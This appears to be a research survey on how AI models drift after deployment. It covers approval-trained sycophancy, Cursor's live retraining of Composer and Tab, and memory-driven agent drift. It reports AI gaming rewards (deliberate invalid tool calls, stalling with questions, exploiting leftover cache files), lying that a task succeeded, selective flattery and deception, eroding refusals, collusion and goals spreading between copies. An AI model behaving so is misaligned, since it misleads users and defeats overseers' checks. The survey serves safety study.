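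User ratings of Anthropic's Claude show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or dictating what to say to a partner. A reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither raised nor lowered the rate of such answers much, so a broader reward can apparently offset some of what user approval alone would encourage.

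### How much weight approval needs

Suppose that a user shows an assistant a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the developer's main reward and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval carries a share w of the total weight, the combined scores are

honest answer: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 0.8 − 0.4w;

flattering answer: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

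The scores are equal when 0.7w = 0.2, so flattery wins once approval carries more than about 29 percent of the weight.

The numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its own, but they show how changes that pass separate tests can do harm together. With thumbs ratings at 20 percent of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.66. Another new signal that favored the same answers, added alone at 15 percent, would also leave the honest answer ahead. With both signals in place, their combined weight w is 35 percent, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.705 to 0.66.

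Strong training can turn such a small lead into a large change in behavior. If the model originally flatters 10 percent of the time, the odds of flattery are 1 to 9. Under Shapira's formula, training multiplies those odds by e^(0.045β), so flattery rises to about 21 percent with β = 20 and 91 percent with β = 100.

Meta tried something similar on a real chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart, then used its predictions as one of three rewards for a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The other two were helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, or 0, 9 or 23 percent of the total.

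| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column reflects reward hacking. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, and the version with the highest weight sometimes did so repeatedly when nobody was leaving. The predictor also tended to give proper refusals lower scores, because people rarely heart them, and safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights don't correspond exactly to w in the example. The losses also began well below 29 percent, which is unsurprising because the point at which approval outweighs the other rewards varies by question.

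### Whether approval creates the tendency

In Shapira's analysis, training can only amplify agreement that the model already shows some of the time. Two recent studies of openly published models suggest that much of this agreement appears early in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three model families after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

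*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of behavior in 13 versions of open models. Base models already deferred to a wrong answer suggested in the question, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. When a user merely objected to their answer, base models mostly kept it, but every post-trained version gave way more often than its base model.

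These results suggest that approval doesn't cause all sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about the April update, because neither study tested a reward based on user ratings of a live product. GPT-4o probably already had some tendency to flatter, and the new mix of rewards strengthened it. OpenAI's remark that its primary reward had been holding sycophancy in check fits this explanation.

### Flattering a few users or all of them

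Researchers had warned about this kind of training before the incident. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, and trained it further on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a faulty tool that the user couldn't see. Reporting the error tended to bring bad ratings, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described harmful urges such as drug use and gave good ratings for encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them.

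The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement. The model still learned to recognize those users from their background, and encouraged them while giving everyone else proper advice. At first the background implied that those users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model behaved the same way without such hints.

Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data had little effect in the setting with harmful urges, even at 75 percent of the training data. This kind of replay worked far better in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, probably because their tasks only disrupted the model's refusals, whereas here the reward kept reinforcing bad behavior. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the lying,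 but the model began talking users out of making the booking. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little or no change.

The simulated ratings were designed to reward harmful answers, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do the same. The model could also identify the users who rewarded such answers. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can't identify them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model then answered 1,000 Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. Other Reddit users had already judged half the posters to be at fault.

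Without validation-seekers in training, the model told about 34 percent of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong, the same as before. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised that share by 3 to 4 points. In the runs where a quarter or half of the users sought validation, it rose by an average of 13 points for a plain post and only slightly less, 11 points, when the poster asked to be told if they were wrong.

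The model could still tell the two groups apart. Before training, it cleared 61 percent of the posters who were not at fault. A standard measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(61%) − z(34%) ≈ 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69,

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. This figure did not fall with training. The model had lowered its standard for clearing anyone, so it also cleared more of the people who deserved it.

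When Zhang and colleagues gave the model each user's goal during training, it behaved more like the one in the 2024 experiment. It told at least 96 percent of posters who said they wanted validation that they were not at fault, whether or not they were, and became stricter with the others. An assistant that has worked for the same clients for months would know much about what each of them likes to hear, so it might learn to flatter selectively. That would be harder to notice than the change in GPT-4o, which was obvious to many users at once. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

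### Training for sales, votes and engagement

Many deployers would reward business results instead of ratings. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two models of about 8 billion weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the winning versions. A second method also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

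Another model, GPT-4o, checked messages about new items for deception and other harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with the second method.

| Task | Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
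| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Social media | Encouraging harmful behavior | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Nine of the ten figures rose. One trained model, for example, advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. The paper's headline numbers are larger because they are relative increases. The 188.6 percent rise in social media disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, and Llama's disinformation fell on the same task.

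The summary also combines results from two training methods when it states that a 6.3 percent gain in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. With the first method, Llama gained 6.3 points and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent. With the second, it gained 5.9 points and its misrepresentation rose by 14.0 percent. The gains measure how far the trained model's share of wins exceeded 50 percent when simulated customers compared its pitches with the original model's, not sales. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

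El and Zou measured the increases against untrained models, so some of the rise may come from fine-tuning itself and not from the audience's choices. The effects were mostly small, but the models trained for only a single pass over choices about 1,024 items. They had instructions to stay truthful throughout. A sales agent that learned from every customer for a year would be under this pressure for much longer, though real customers can return a product that doesn't match its description.

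### What OpenAI changed

After the incident, OpenAI said it would treat behavior such as deception and sycophancy as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give testers' impressions more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

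That last change would probably help with some harms more than others, because a user who still believes the flattery has no reason to complain about it later. In the Claude data, users gave below-average ratings to conversations in which they regretted something they had done on the model's advice, but above-average ratings to those in which Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a false belief.

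Neither account includes results from these changes. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. This is encouraging, but GPT-5 differs from the earlier model in many ways, so the improvement can't be credited to the new release process. Such tests can also miss a lot. In Zhang's experiment, established sycophancy tests barely registered a change that was obvious in the Reddit posts.

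### Learning without a pause

For the April 2025 update, OpenAI trained one new version of GPT-4o on feedback it had already collected, tested and released it, and could restore the old one. The incident is evidence of how an approval signal can affect a model's behavior. But GPT-4o was not learning on the job, so the incident doesn't show how a system would change if it learned from approval continuously.

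Continuous learning would remove the pause between updates in which OpenAI caught the problem. About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback. A system that updated every six hours would have gone through about 20 versions in that time, and people's reactions to each flattering version would have helped to train the next. This pace is realistic, since Cursor already retrains a coding model on data from its users every few hours.

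Frequent updates could also let a developer correct a fault sooner, but only if something other than the reward reveals it. OpenAI's staff recognized the problem from how people were using the model and what they were saying about it. By April 30, several journalists were looking into the story (Willison, 2025). Such public alarm depends on many people using the same version, so it would be missing if a single user had trained a personal agent to flatter only them.

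## Cursor's coding model, retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor is a code editor with AI models built in. Its maker, also called Cursor, has trained two of them almost continuously on users' reactions. One, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit. The other, Composer, is an agent that reads files, changes code and runs commands on request. Both come closer to on-the-job learning than GPT-4o did, because people's reactions to each version help train the next one within hours. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The editor is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

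### Teaching Tab when to suggest nothing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its suggestion, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how Cursor used these reactions to reduce unwanted suggestions. GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, had used a separate small model to hide suggestions that scored below 15 percent. Cursor changed Tab itself instead, by giving each of its decisions a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

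0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance therefore has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The model scores best by suggesting nothing when the chance is below 25 percent, and Cursor can move that threshold by changing the two numbers. The real reward also depended on the length of a suggestion and the opportunity to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

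The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed far fewer.

However, GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore also began to measure how many accepted characters stayed in the code. Cursor's adjustment for length may serve a similar purpose.

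### Why the data must come from the current model

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a type of reinforcement learning. If s is the state of the code, a is what the model does and R is the reward, then

change in weights ∝ average of [R × gradient of log π(a|s)].

The average has to be taken over the current model's actions. An update changes how the model acts, so records from before it no longer show what the model would do.

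Suppose one version of the model proposes a large rewrite in half of all cases, users dislike most of these rewrites, and an update cuts the share to a tenth. The old records then contain five times as many rewrites as the new model would propose. If Cursor continued training on those records, it would keep discouraging rewrites, and the model might start avoiding ones that users wanted. Cursor says it uses fresh data partly because old data makes training more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

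Cursor must therefore release each version before it can collect the right data for the next update. For Tab, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which about 25 to 33 million requests would arrive. Because release is a step in the training, any test beforehand has to be quick.

### One cycle of Composer

Composer's cycle takes about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described it in March 2026:

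1. *Serve.* Cursor gives users the current version of the model, called a checkpoint.
2. *Collect.* Software in the editor records how people respond, and each cycle gathers billions of tokens.
3. *Score.* Cursor turns the responses into rewards.
4. *Update.* The training software calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
5. *Test.* Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its internal tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work, to look for significant declines.
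6. *Deploy.* If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the cycle starts again. Otherwise Cursor can keep the old one.

Cursor has not published the full reward. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output. Part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes.

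In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, live training made the agent's edits 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the code. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent and response time by 10.3 percent. Cursor gives no margins of error and does not say how many cycles these gains took. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, because the programmer usually has to run the code, though the edit could stay because nobody checked it.

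Most of Composer's ability came from training that preceded the live updates. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), further pretraining on code and reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions raised the score to 61.3. The gains from live training look much smaller, though they are on different measures. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs models for Cursor, called live training the "cherry on top".

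On the podcast, Cassano and Dzhulgakov gave several reasons for this division of work. A model has to be good already, or people won't use it and will give no feedback. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, so the training software can compare the attempts, whereas a real user sees only one. A failed attempt in a simulation wastes some computing time, but a failed attempt in live use spoils someone's work. The main advantage of live training is that Cursor doesn't have to simulate the user, which is much harder than simulating the user's computer.

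### How Composer avoided bad scores

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in live use. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to send an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because it would then avoid a negative reward.

Broken calls helped Composer's score because Cursor discarded those examples, which has roughly the same effect on the weights as giving them a reward of zero. Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30 percent chance of success. An honest attempt then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. With these rewards, a broken call scores better than an honest attempt on any task where failure is more likely than success. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.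 It does not say how its staff noticed them.

Tab's reward is structured much like Composer's. Tab earns zero for suggesting nothing, and Cursor wanted it to hold back when it was unsure. But a similar zero gave Composer an incentive to give up on hard tasks that people had asked it to do.

The second case was harder to recognize because it involved clarifying questions, which users often want. Composer learned to ask them to put off risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became a worse choice than editing, however often the model asked. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor caught the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward until the editing rate stabilized, but it has not published the new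 formula.

Cursor argues that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward just gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work doesn't get done, so each hack works like a bug report. This argument depends on the reward matching what users want, which it did not in either of these cases. Cursor's staff caught the drop in editing because they were tracking a separate number. A hack that users liked, such as flattery, could last much longer, and so could one that nobody measured. For example, an edit with a hidden security flaw might stay in the code for years and still count as a success.

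Simulated training produced other hacks, which exploited leftover information. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one attempt, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the deleted function's signature, the line that defines its inputs and outputs. In another exercise, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found these cases with monitoring tools that use AI agents. Cursor could therefore catch some hacks in simulation before they reached users, but the trick with clarifying questions depended on how the company scored real conversations.

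### What the tests before each release cover

Apart from CursorBench, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists five tests of behavior: whether the model handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions, avoids editing when someone has only asked a question, writes good code and comments, and copes with interruptions. These are sensible tests for a programming assistant, and the one on needless editing concerns a limit that users care about. The report doesn't describe any of them as a test of refusals or honesty.

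Neither Cursor nor anyone else appears to have published safety measurements across successive live checkpoints, so there is no direct evidence on whether this kind of learning weakens alignment training. At one update every five hours, Composer would go through about 1,750 versions in a year. If each update removed 1 percent of a trained disposition, as in the first row of the earlier toy model, half of it would be gone in about two weeks. The real rate is probably far lower for programming, but one round of tests might miss a small loss that would add up over a year of updates.

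The simulated training includes a penalty on KL divergence. Cursor does not say whether live training also includes one or, if it does, which version of the model the divergence is measured from.

Tests in a simulated session may also miss bad behavior. Cassano said on the podcast that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and then try tricks that earn a better reward there. Cursor runs CursorBench on the same simulated machines that it uses for training. Live monitoring avoids this problem, but it detects bad behavior only after users have encountered it.

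### How far the case supports the forecast

Cursor has shown that learning from deployment can work in a commercial product. But Composer does not learn a job the way Patel's video editor does. All its users share one set of weights, so the live training mostly improves behavior that many programmers want. It would not teach the model why one firm avoids a certain library, for instance. The weights also stay fixed between releases.

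Cursor also decides which reactions count as rewards, which tests a checkpoint must pass and whether to release it. When Composer began asking too many questions, Cursor could change the reward for everyone at once. A developer could not do this with a system that updated itself on each user's computer.

Few others are known to do the same. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a version of the loop that RLinf, an open-source project, built for code completion, with an A/B test before release. No other large company appears to have published a description of a similar loop by late 2026, though some may run one privately. Cursor has trained its own newer models in a more ordinary way. In July 2026, its *Introducing Grok 4.5* described a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents, but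 did not mention live retraining. Using such records to train the next model is slower than live retraining, but it leaves time for proper tests.

### Work that takes weeks to judge

Users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work longer in the background and return to the user only every few hours, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because people would be judging a finished result. Cassano expects Cursor will have to lengthen its update cycle as tasks get longer.

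For a marketing plan that takes three weeks to show results, the mismatch would be severe. Three weeks is 504 hours, so with an update every five hours,

504 ÷ 5 ≈ 100

newer versions would have replaced the model before the first result came in. The data would then describe a model that no longer existed. If the developer instead waited for each result before updating, the system would learn only about 17 times a year. That would leave plenty of time for safety tests, but learning would be slow.

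The developer could avoid the delay by rewarding something that happens sooner, such as the client's reaction to a first draft. This would bring back the problem OpenAI had with approval, since a plan can please a client and still fail. Even with a reliable final result, it is hard to tell which of several hundred steps caused it, a difficulty known as credit assignment. For Composer 2.5, Cursor partly addressed this by inserting a hint at the point where the model went wrong, then training the model to behave as it would have with the hint. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the hint would list the available tools. This works when someone can identify the mistake, which is much harder when the mistake is a poor judgment in the first week of a marketing campaign.

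Cursor has since trained Grok 4.7 with more reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. This may make models better at long tasks, but this training happens before release and doesn't solve the problem of learning from results that arrive slowly once a model is in use.

### A separate model for each customer

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or kinds of work. Such versions would be closer to what Patel envisions, and firms might also prefer them for privacy. Cursor's staff have already looked into whether confidential data reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

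The main obstacle is the amount of data. Jackson and colleagues say the signal from users is noisy and training needs large batches to make progress. If one customer supplied a thousandth of Composer's traffic, a batch that now takes five hours to collect would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months. Cursor could use smaller batches, but each update would depend more on chance and on the habits of a few people. A small adapter on top of the shared model might need less data, though Cursor has not said it plans to use one.

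Oversight would become harder too. If a thousand customers each got a new version every five hours, about 4,800 models would need testing every day. A fall in editing is easy to see across all of Cursor's users, but at a firm with twenty programmers it could look like a quiet week. If those programmers liked code that skipped security checks, their model could learn to leave the checks out.

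## Agents that change by accumulating memories

A firm can change an agent a good deal without retraining it. Many agents keep a growing store of notes while their weights stay fixed, and as the notes accumulate, alignment training may work less well than it did at release. Several groups have tested this since 2025, and in most of their experiments, agents refused less often or broke more rules as their memories grew, sometimes even when every memory came from harmless work.

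### How notes shape a decision

An agent with a memory writes notes after a task, condenses them from time to time, and retrieves the ones that seem relevant to the next request. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, keeps plain text files that it reads and edits directly, as Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remembering More, Risking More*. Other agents search a database for the notes most similar to the request. Some agents also save files of skills, which can influence later work much as notes do.

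Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a customer service agent that came to offer refunds nobody had asked for. An invented sequence shows how that can happen:

1. *Write.* A customer's lamp arrives broken. The agent refunds it, gets five stars and notes "Refunded lamp, rating 5".
2. *Write again.* Another customer wants to return a worn coat after the deadline. The agent explains the policy, gets one star and notes "Explained policy, rating 1".
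3. *Condense.* After forty such cases, the agent merges its notes into one line: "Refunds lead to high ratings." The line omits that most of those customers were owed a refund.
4. *Retrieve.* A new customer asks how to tighten a loose lamp shade. The search returns the summary and two notes about refunded lamps.
5. *Decide.* The agent offers a refund.

Every note in this sequence is true, but the agent goes wrong because it recorded what earned a good rating without recording why the refund was right.

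Condensing a note can also make it false. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mild spicy food. One rewrite drops "mild", another changes "likes" to "loves", and the agent then suggests ghost pepper wings.

Some systems let unused notes fade. Under one rule that Lam and colleagues describe, a note's weight is

w = e^(−(t/η)^κ),

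where t is the time since the agent last used it, η (eta) sets how long notes last, and κ (kappa) sets the shape of the decline. With η = 30 days and κ = 1, a note that has gone unused for 90 days keeps only e⁻³ ≈ 5 percent of its weight. A warning about a rare danger could easily go unused for that long. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that keep whichever memories helped to complete tasks. Such systems gradually discard memories that matter for safety, and afterwards the agent has no record that the limit existed.

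### Fewer refusals after three rounds

In their main memory experiment, Shao and colleagues used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large Chinese model. The agent worked through a standard set of software bugs for three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its context.

| Condition | Refused | Produced harmful code |
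|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With strategies from three rounds | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With strategies, and told to treat them as reference only | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The remaining answers, a quarter of the total in the second row, were neither refusals nor successful attacks. With the reminder in the third row, the agent regained 20 of the 72 refusals it had lost. The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from the content of the strategies and how much from having more text about coding in the context.

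A second experiment tested whether past success would lead agents to act against the people they served. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings. In one medical case where reassurance had earned good ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Leading models chose the harmful option in more than 60 percent of cases, but never did so without the memories. A reminder like the one in the coding experiment lowered the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would build up such a one-sided record itself.

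The researchers also let an agent collect its own memories through 100 simulated customer conversations, testing it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behavior was stable until the 60th conversation, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. That is a plausible trigger, but the experiment used only one scenario and ten test requests, so the timing may be due in large part to chance.

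### Rules that stopped paying

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied agents that learned from experience that breaking a trained rule could be rewarded. They trained small Qwen3 models to follow a rule, some with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and others with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The models then acted for several rounds with their past choices and rewards in the context.

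In the first test, an agent could solve mathematics problems with a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7 points, or by reasoning alone, at a cost of 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool is therefore worth its extra cost if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than

0.5 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or

0.5 ÷ 5 = 10 percentage points on a hard one.

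The agents sensibly skipped the tool on easy problems, but then began skipping it on hard ones too. Over five rounds of experience with easy problems, the DPO model's use of the tool on hard problems fell from 59.2 to 28.7 percent, and its accuracy fell from 62.4 to 49.0 percent. The GRPO model's tool use fell from 57.3 to 17.2 percent. The untrained model also used the tool less over time, but it lost only 4.5 points of accuracy and ended slightly more accurate than both trained versions.

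In the second test, eight agents chose for three rounds whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20 percent; if too few did, each colluder lost 20 percent. An agent that stayed out kept what it had. If p is the chance of success, colluding pays on average when

1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) > 1, or p > 0.5.

Training against collusion worked at first. When collusion required four agents to succeed, 76.8 percent of untrained agents colluded, compared with 57.1 percent after DPO and 35.7 percent after GRPO. But the agents could see one another's choices and results, and in one run with GRPO-trained agents, the number colluding rose from five in the first round to seven in the second and all eight in the third. Experience can also reinforce a trained rule if breaking it goes badly. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell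 almost to zero.

The third test was a bargaining game in which each agent had to push a price up or down according to its role. Over six rounds, the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly abandoned their roles, while DPO-trained agents mostly kept to theirs. Han and colleagues' conclusion that current alignment methods offer only limited protection therefore fits two of their three tests. The rules tested, such as using a tool or keeping to a role, are also recent and narrow additions to small models, and are probably easier to unlearn than a refusal that a developer has trained at length.

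### Replications and contrary results

Later work has separated the effect of experience from that of a longer prompt. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents gather experience from harmless web tasks and retrieve three pieces of it at each step. As a control, they replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks each agent carried out.

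| Model | No experience | With harmless experience | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Experience raised the rate of harmful behavior by an average of 12 points, while extra text raised it by about one. In a simulated household, experience raised it by about 7 points and extra text made no clear difference. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the content of the notes, nearly all of which describe how to get something done and so push the agent toward acting. Retrieving more notes raised the rate further. Adding memories of refusals limited the harmful behavior but also made agents refuse legitimate work, much as replaying safe answers did in the fine-tuning experiments.

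*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the tests with ratings and past success on newer models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro became less safe with memories, and reminders helped only partly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four domains, but it got somewhat worse in Zhao's browser tests, so its safety may depend on the kind of task.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, gave nine models memories that included misleading entries, then asked related questions over three rounds and stored each answer. On questions asking for advice, the bad memories did harm from the start. The models gave unsafe answers 76 percent of the time in the first round and 75 percent in the third. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticized caution, the rate rose from 76 to 86 percent over the three rounds. In a second set of tasks, where agents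 used office tools, unsafe behavior increased with each round. Two models tested without any memory did about as badly, so memory can't explain that increase.

With biased feedback, safety instructions lowered the third-round rate of unsafe answers to advice questions from 86 to 70 percent. Giving the model web search and a tool for correcting its own memories lowered it to 50 percent.

### How many interactions it takes

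*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives an order-of-magnitude estimate that marked drift appears after about 1,000 interactions, and credits it to simulations by Lam and colleagues. However, the main text of Lam's paper is conceptual and contains neither a simulation nor that figure. A simulation in *Agent Drift* (2026) produced detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions. Neither number comes from observing a deployed agent, and a simulation of this kind mostly reflects the rate of change its designer assumed.

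What Lam and colleagues do provide is a bound. If each rewriting of a memory adds an error of at most ε (epsilon), then after T rewritings

error ≤ T × ε.

If the system also keeps an unchangeable log of events and corrects its notes against the log every N rewritings, the error stays near N × ε or below, however long the agent works. With ε = 0.1 percent, 1,000 rewritings without correction could add up to an error of 100 percent, while correcting the notes every 50 rewritings would hold it to about 5 percent. This assumes that each correction leaves little error behind. The limit also applies only to the accuracy of the notes, and the refund agent went wrong even though its notes were accurate.

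The experiments suggest that drift doesn't follow a single pattern over time. In Zhao's tests, harmful behavior rose early and then leveled off above its starting rate, although it kept rising in runs of up to 800 steps. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift within long conversations stabilized, and that reminders lowered the level at which it did. Nobody appears to have tracked an agent's values through a year of real work.

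### Values that spread between copies

Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that when many copies of an AI share a memory, some values may spread more readily than others. If one copy, given an unusually ambitious task, adopts a long-term goal that requires influence over people or computers, it has a reason to win over other copies, because they could help it achieve the goal. A copy that only wants to finish today's invoices has no such reason. Influence-seeking goals might therefore spread even if they arise very rarely, and tests before release could miss them because they appear only in certain real situations.

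Whether a value spreads also depends on how readily other copies adopt it. If an affected copy leaves a note that 50 others read, and 1 percent of them take up the goal, each case leads to

50 × 0.01 = 0.5

new cases, and the goal dies out. At 3 percent, each case leads to 1.5, and after ten rounds there would be about 58 new cases for each original one. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for a goal that arose by itself.

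Researchers have observed parts of this process:

- *Notes passing between agents.* In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations turned an internal software registry into a message board, and later agents built on what earlier ones had written there.
- *A trait spreading in public.* xAI's chatbot Grok went through a period of calling itself "MechaHitler" on X, and Redwood Research treats this as a case of a trait spreading through posts that the model could read.
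- *Goals passing through memory.* Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, found that agents instructed to hold a harmful goal passed it on to a normal agent in 58 percent of runs, and in 18 percent when their instructions described only values.

None of these cases shows a model developing a desire for influence on its own and then spreading it. The Grok case suggests that a trait can spread through imitation alone, even if the model has no wish to spread it. Mallen's argument is plausible but is still a conjecture about which values would do best.

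Even agents that influence one another don't always converge. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave agents opposing opinions on a policy issue. In all five models tested without discussion, every agent kept its side for 20 rounds. When the agents talked, those based on GPT-4.1 stayed in separate camps, while those based on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave up their assigned positions. Changing an assigned opinion after hearing arguments may be reasonable, so this is weak evidence about values such as honesty, but it does suggest that newer models aren't necessarily harder to sway.

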